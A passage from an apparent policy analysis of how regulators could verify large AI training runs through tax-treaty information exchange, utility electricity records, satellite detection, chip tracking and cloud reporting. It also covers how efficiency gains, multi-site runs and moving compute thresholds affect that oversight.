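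Both require the information to be "foreseeably relevant" to tax. The requesting authority must show a reasonable possibility that the records will help it apply its tax laws, and it can't go on a "fishing expedition". Britain's HMRC could ask Malaysia for a subsidiary's electricity bills to check what its British parent had paid for computing, but it couldn't ask for a list of every Malaysian data center above 10 MW on behalf of an AI regulator. Since 2012 the OECD has accepted requests about groups of unnamed taxpayers, but the authority must explain why it believes members of the group have broken tax law.

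The receiving country must keep the information secret and normally use it only for tax. Article 26 allows other uses if the laws of both countries permit them and the supplying country's tax authority agrees. The OECD added this exception to its model tax treaty in 2012, so many older treaties lack it. The multilateral convention requires only that the supplying country's law and tax authority allow the other use, but the receiving country's tax secrecy rules still apply.

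HMRC could thus pass those electricity bills to an AI regulator only if British and Malaysian law both allowed this and Malaysia's tax authority consented. The OECD's commentary gives money laundering, corruption and terrorist financing as examples of matters important enough to justify sharing. Few countries have laws that would treat AI training as such a matter.

An American regulator would have even less to work with. The United States has no general income tax treaty with Malaysia, the UAE or Saudi Arabia. All three have joined the multilateral convention as amended in 2010, but the US Senate has not approved the amendments, so the convention doesn't apply between the United States and these countries.

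### What a host government could share

A separate agreement with the host's energy ministry or utility would avoid the limits on tax information. Malaysia already collects useful data. AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026) reported that data centers' share of electricity use reached a record 9.3 percent in the second week of August, compared with an average of 7 percent for the year. Officials need fairly prompt consumption figures to calculate a weekly share. They could send a foreign regulator the same kind of quarterly site list that a domestic utility might provide.

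The head of Malaysia's Energy Commission attributed the August record to cooling in hot weather, but an outside regulator could easily have mistaken it for a surge in computing. The agreement should therefore provide for separate computing and cooling figures where operators measure both.

Metering should cover on-site power too. Malaysia now requires new data centers to show they have their own power and water supplies before connecting to the grid, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). Telecompaper's *DayOne and TNB explore 1.5 GW on-site power supply* reported that DayOne, a Singapore-based operator, is exploring up to 1.5 GW of on-site generation in Selangor with Tenaga's power plant subsidiary.

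Malaysia has some reason to cooperate, because its data centers depend on American chips. In November its trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers' operations, including their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). The government also planned to notify 117 approved data center projects of the new US requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

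Washington could make chip exports conditional on sharing meter readings. It has already secured larger concessions from the UAE, which agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for access to chips. But Emirati utility records might be a less trustworthy check on G42 than American ones are on a private developer, because in the UAE the utility and its customer may answer to the same leadership.

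### Estimating power without the host's help

If a host refuses to cooperate, outsiders can look for the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searches satellite images for data centers. In a small sample, it found every one above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones. Satellites can also detect heat, which helps when the building is disguised. However, Wasil and colleagues note that an owner could pump the heat into a large body of water. If the UAE puts data centers inside mountains, ground sensors might pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, but someone would have to place the sensors nearby.

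National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal one training run. Zanon's comparison implies that the UAE's current demand is about 20 GW, so a 49 MW run would add a quarter of 1 percent. Changes in demand caused by the weather would easily hide it. To detect the run, an investigating state would need the grid data or secret measurements that Wasil and colleagues had in mind.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors should track chips rather than search for data centers. Chips are easier to track because only a few factories make them. They calculate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a government could hide that. Such a site could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two months, while a run of 10²⁶ would take 19 months.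 They accept that monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where the regulator doesn't have to contend with another state.

Tracking chips also leaves gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. They also conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Import records might narrow the search, since a country that bought far more chips than its known data centers could hold would have to be keeping the excess elsewhere.

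### Would closer records at home drive training abroad?

Nobody appears to have measured whether reporting rules make developers train elsewhere, so the evidence is indirect. After China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, many miners shipped their machines abroad within months, though some stayed and mined in secret. This shows that computing can move quickly, but the ban threatened the miners' whole business. When the US government asked miners only for data in 2024, they challenged the request in court.

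Chinese AI companies have also used data centers in Malaysia. They had a strong reason to rent abroad, because export controls limited the chips they could buy at home. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the new US restrictions threaten Malaysian projects that rely on Chinese demand for AI.

Access to power is also a strong motive for training abroad, since each year spent waiting for a grid connection can cost a 50 MW site half a billion dollars in lost revenue. Form EIA-872, by contrast, would take about nine hours to fill in. A developer might worry more about leaks of commercially sensitive data than the paperwork, but abroad it would have to trust a landlord, utility and government with much the same information.

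Moving also has drawbacks. Malaysia's major grid projects typically take five to ten years, according to Xinhua, and data centers in the Gulf have come under missile and drone attack. American tax law favors staying. A company can deduct domestic research costs immediately but must spread the deduction for foreign research over 15 years, and the research credit doesn't cover work done abroad. The IRS might not treat a run as foreign research if the engineers directing it were in California, but servers that an American company owns and uses mainly abroad don't qualify for the full first-year deduction.

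Closer records would therefore probably drive few honest developers abroad, but a dishonest one might leave, particularly if the rules covered only domestic sites. Lawmakers could remove much of the advantage of leaving by requiring developers to supply electricity bills and cloud invoices for every large run, wherever it took place. A regulator would find a foreign bill harder to verify, but it could compare the bill with the chip export records for the same site.

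## Efficiency gains and runs spread over many sites

Most of the records described so far work better for large training runs than for small ones, and training a model of a given ability takes less power every year. Newer chips do more operations per kilowatt-hour, so the same meter reading can correspond to a larger run. Developers also find methods that need fewer operations, so a run below a legal threshold can produce a model that once required a run above it. Some developers have also begun to spread single runs over several data centers, so no one site's records cover the whole run.

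### Chips that do more per kilowatt-hour

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the most common estimate, 40 percent a year. The figure comes from only a few chips, and EPRI gives an uncertainty range of 30 to 60 percent. EPRI also cites a slower rate of 26 percent a year for a broader set of graphics chips from 2010 to 2023.

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a newer calculation, gives a similar result: the energy per 16-bit operation falls by about 31 percent a year, so each joule buys 45 percent more operations. Progress has slowed, however. The same data imply a fall of only 23 percent a year between Nvidia's A100 in 2020 and its B200 in 2024. At each chip's lowest precision, the energy per operation falls by 42 percent a year over the long run.

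A compute threshold counts operations, so a regulator that only enforces a fixed threshold can ignore better training methods. Chip improvements of 40 percent a year would alone take more than 11 years to cut a run's power use from 50 MW to 1 MW. Changing the number format can shorten that time considerably. On Rubin chips in 8-bit format, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations already needs about 4.6 MW, which would fall to 1 MW in another four and a half years at the same rate.

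### Methods that need fewer operations

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by comparing how much computation it took to train models that get the same test scores. Ho and colleagues did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they found the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3).

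*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a factor of about 3, based on the fall in the price of running open models after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. This measures savings in inference, so its agreement with the training figure is encouraging but not conclusive.

Other estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The guess includes gains from post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use for training, tests become too easy within a few years, and one critic argues that the growth rate in Ho's earlier paper could be as much as nine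 times too high.

The highest serious estimate is a factor of about 60 per year, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. The estimate is based on the model that reached each score with the least computation. Ho warns that fitting trend lines to so few models gives very noisy results.

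Small developers may gain less than any of these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important improvements cut computation by a larger factor in larger runs. In its experiments, replacing an older model design with the modern one reduced the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny run and 26 in a run 30 times larger. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from developers' growing budgets.

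### From 50 MW to 1 MW

If the energy needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year, a model that takes 50 MW for 90 days today would take about 12 MW next year, 3 MW in two years and 0.8 MW in three. A site of that last size would be below the 1 MW limit of the proposed Form EIA-872.

The middle estimates give a gain close to fourfold, since 2.7 times fewer operations and 40 percent better chips multiply to 3.8. The table shows the same calculation with other measured rates.

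| Operations needed fall each year by a factor of | Chips improve by | Load after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 26% | 22 MW | 9.7 MW | 4.3 MW | 4.8 years |
| 2.7 | 40% | 13 MW | 3.5 MW | 0.9 MW | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 40% | 3.6 MW | 0.3 MW | 0.02 MW | 18 months |
| 60 | 40% | 0.6 MW | 0.007 MW | Under 0.001 MW | 11 months |

The last row is hard to believe beyond about a year, because it implies that after three years the run would need 84 watts, a small fraction of what one accelerator draws. In the other rows, a regulator has between one and a half and five years before a site could train an equivalent model without having to file.

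The law's compute thresholds would stop covering the model before the survey stopped covering the site. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, any improvement in methods would put an equivalent one below the American thresholds. If efficiency improves by a factor of 2.7 a year, the equivalent model falls below the EU's 10²⁵ after 2.3 years, about seven months before the site drops below 1 MW. During those months the survey would still cover the site, but the developer would have no compute-based duty to report the model.

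In practice, a developer would probably train such a model in a larger data center that does file, where the run would be indistinguishable within the site's total. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates how many runs of that size the biggest site could complete in a month. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU threshold. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have capacity for more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

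### The largest runs keep growing

Developers of the most advanced models spend these savings on stronger models, so their runs use more power every year. In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast how much more. They assumed that the computation in the largest runs would keep growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, that hardware would become 33 to 52 percent more efficient, and that runs would last 10 to 20 percent longer. With values near the middle of those ranges:

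Growth in power = 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) = 2.6 times a year

The forecast starts from a largest run of about 100 MW in early 2025. With growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, the largest run reaches 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The same rates imply roughly 400 to 640 MW in November 2026.

Several sites are now big enough for that. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the power capacity of the computing equipment, excluding cooling, as 1,037 MW at Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, 946 MW at Colossus 2, and 824 MW at OpenAI's site in Abilene. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a factor of 2.3 a year, which is within the forecast's range.

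These data also provide a check on chip efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. Power grows 2.3-fold a year, so the largest sites have been getting about 43 percent more computing from each megawatt every year.

There is much less evidence about single runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still reports fivefold annual growth in the computation used to train frontier language models since 2020. But an undated summary by Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At that rate of growth, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026. Companies may have done such runs without disclosing them, or used their new sites for other work.

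Some evidence supports the second explanation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, though Epoch's analysts didn't expect GPT-6 to repeat this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies have put much of their computing into experiments with better training recipes. The 2026 data therefore support the forecast for site size, but not yet for run size.

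### Which models a regulator could still see

A regulator monitoring frontier AI can expect electricity records to remain useful for many years. A site drawing hundreds of megawatts exceeds every size limit in the surveys and registers. Even if growth stopped at 1 GW, chip efficiency improving by 40 percent a year would take about 20 years to reduce the power needed for a run with the same number of operations to 1 MW.

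However, outsiders can already find most of these sites. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with 15.7 GW of computing equipment, largely using permits and satellite images. Utility records would mainly add more accurate consumption figures.

A regulator that tries to track every model with a given ability would begin to miss new ones within a few years, but it would have some warning, because a new ability usually appears first in a large run. If tests of a frontier model revealed a dangerous ability, the regulator could expect much smaller runs to reproduce it before long, and governments could use the time to prepare. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that limits based on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

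### One run in several places

Companies may spread a run over several sites simply because one site can't get enough power. Google trained its Gemini models at data centers in more than one metropolitan area, and has reportedly linked others 15 to 50 miles apart. EPRI notes that greater distances slow the exchange of results and require expensive fiber-optic connections.

Nobody appears to have measured how fast the practice of spreading training runs over many sites is growing. In October 2025, researchers at Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but they expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Each of the dozen sites would average more than 800 MW, so all of them would appear in a register. A regulator would see a dozen very large data centers but might not realize that they were training one model.

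Records kept per site can miss a smaller run that is split between sites. A run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s needs 105 GWh, which three sites could share at 35 GWh each. A regulator that set aside every site using less than 70 GWh a year would dismiss all three if they used little electricity for anything else. This could happen even if every meter reading and survey return were accurate, and the sites might have three different utilities.

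How much this matters depends on what the law demands. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few large data centers if nothing restricts them. Under a ban, they expect violators to work covertly across many sites, so inspectors might have to monitor data centers with as few as 5,000 chips. The current thresholds mostly require reports, and a developer who spread out a run to avoid reporting would make it slower and more expensive.

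### Growing shares of reinforcement learning and inference

In reinforcement learning, the machines that produce the model's answers don't all have to exchange results at every step. EPRI suggests that this could also make it easier to spread a training run over several sites.

Final training runs already account for a small part of the computing at a developer's sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and inference. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) shows that final runs took less than a quarter of research computing at three developers, including OpenAI. If both shares apply to the same period, less than an eighth of OpenAI's computing went into the runs that produced its released models.

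Inference can also make a model more capable, since a reasoning model often gives better answers when it works on a problem for longer. Barnett warns that governments may eventually have to monitor inference as well. A threshold on training operations doesn't count the computation used for inference, and although an electricity meter records the power that computation uses, the reading doesn't show that the model became more capable.

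### Recognizing a split workload

Cloud companies are better placed than utilities to notice that several jobs are parts of one run. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, studied developers who divide their work to stay below a reporting threshold. The two compare this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid money-laundering checks, and conclude that regulators could probably detect it.

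Their conclusion depends on fewer than ten cloud companies being able to host frontier training. Those companies would also have to verify who their customers are, record the hardware, time, energy and network traffic each job uses, and report large jobs to a central body. Cloud companies already collect much of this information, and the reports could identify customers by number instead of name. The goal is to delay a cheating developer rather than stop it. If a run that normally takes about 100 days took three years, the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

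This analysis describes what should be possible and was not tested on real customer records. The central reporting it relies on exists only in part, and cloud companies in different countries would have to take part. The approach also helps less with Google, Meta and xAI, which train on their own companies' hardware and would be reporting on themselves. Utility records could provide a partial check on those reports, since the energy a company reports for its jobs shouldn't exceed what its sites used, or fall far short of it without an explanation.

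### Thresholds that move

Lawmakers could adjust thresholds as efficiency improves, though they would first have to decide whether to raise or lower them. Article 51 of the EU AI Act already provides for the Commission to amend its threshold in response to better algorithms and hardware.

A threshold has to rise to follow the frontier. Epoch AI expects 200 or more models to exceed 10²⁶ by 2030. If the threshold stays there, developers will have to file reports on many models that are far behind the leaders. A threshold that grew fivefold a year would reach about 10²⁸ after three years and still cover only the largest runs.

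A threshold meant to track a given ability has to fall as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves by a factor of 2.7 a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would fall to 5 × 10²⁴ after three years. If the true factor were 10, it should have fallen to 10²³, so lawmakers who relied on the lower estimate would have set it 50 times too high. Testing models for the ability itself would avoid this error, but only for models that the regulator knows about.

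The size limit for data centers would have to fall too, which would increase both reporting time and needless inquiries. Form EIA-872 would take 1,400 respondents nearly nine hours each, or about 12,600 hours a year. If a lower limit covered 10,000 sites, the total would be about 90,000 hours. A check that wrongly flagged one site in 50 would lead to 28 needless inquiries among 1,400 sites and 200 among 10,000. The error rate would probably rise as well, because many ordinary businesses also have small, steady loads. Barnett accepts that monitoring smaller clusters is more intrusive, but is mainly concerned with enforcing a ban, where missing one run could matter much more.

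### Totals for each company

A regulator could instead add up each developer's computing across all its sites. The three sites with 35 GWh each would then count as 105 GWh for one company. OpenAI has published company-wide totals like this, which rose from 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the close of 2025.

Defining the total is harder than adding it up. Cloud companies own nearly all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the regulator would need reports from those companies and would have to avoid counting the same electricity twice. Cloud companies also run the developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that how this work is counted can change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent. For 2025, Anthropic's reported spending on computing was 42 percent of OpenAI's, while an OpenAI memo implied that Anthropic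 had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI. Both figures could be right, because prices, chips and the timing of growth differ between the two companies.

A company total would also produce many false alarms if the regulator treated it as evidence of training. A company that uses 105 GWh in a year averages only 12 MW, and it could easily use all of that for inference or advertising. The total would be more useful as an upper limit on what the company could have trained. For companies that own their servers, a group tax return could help check the total, since the return already combines many sites.
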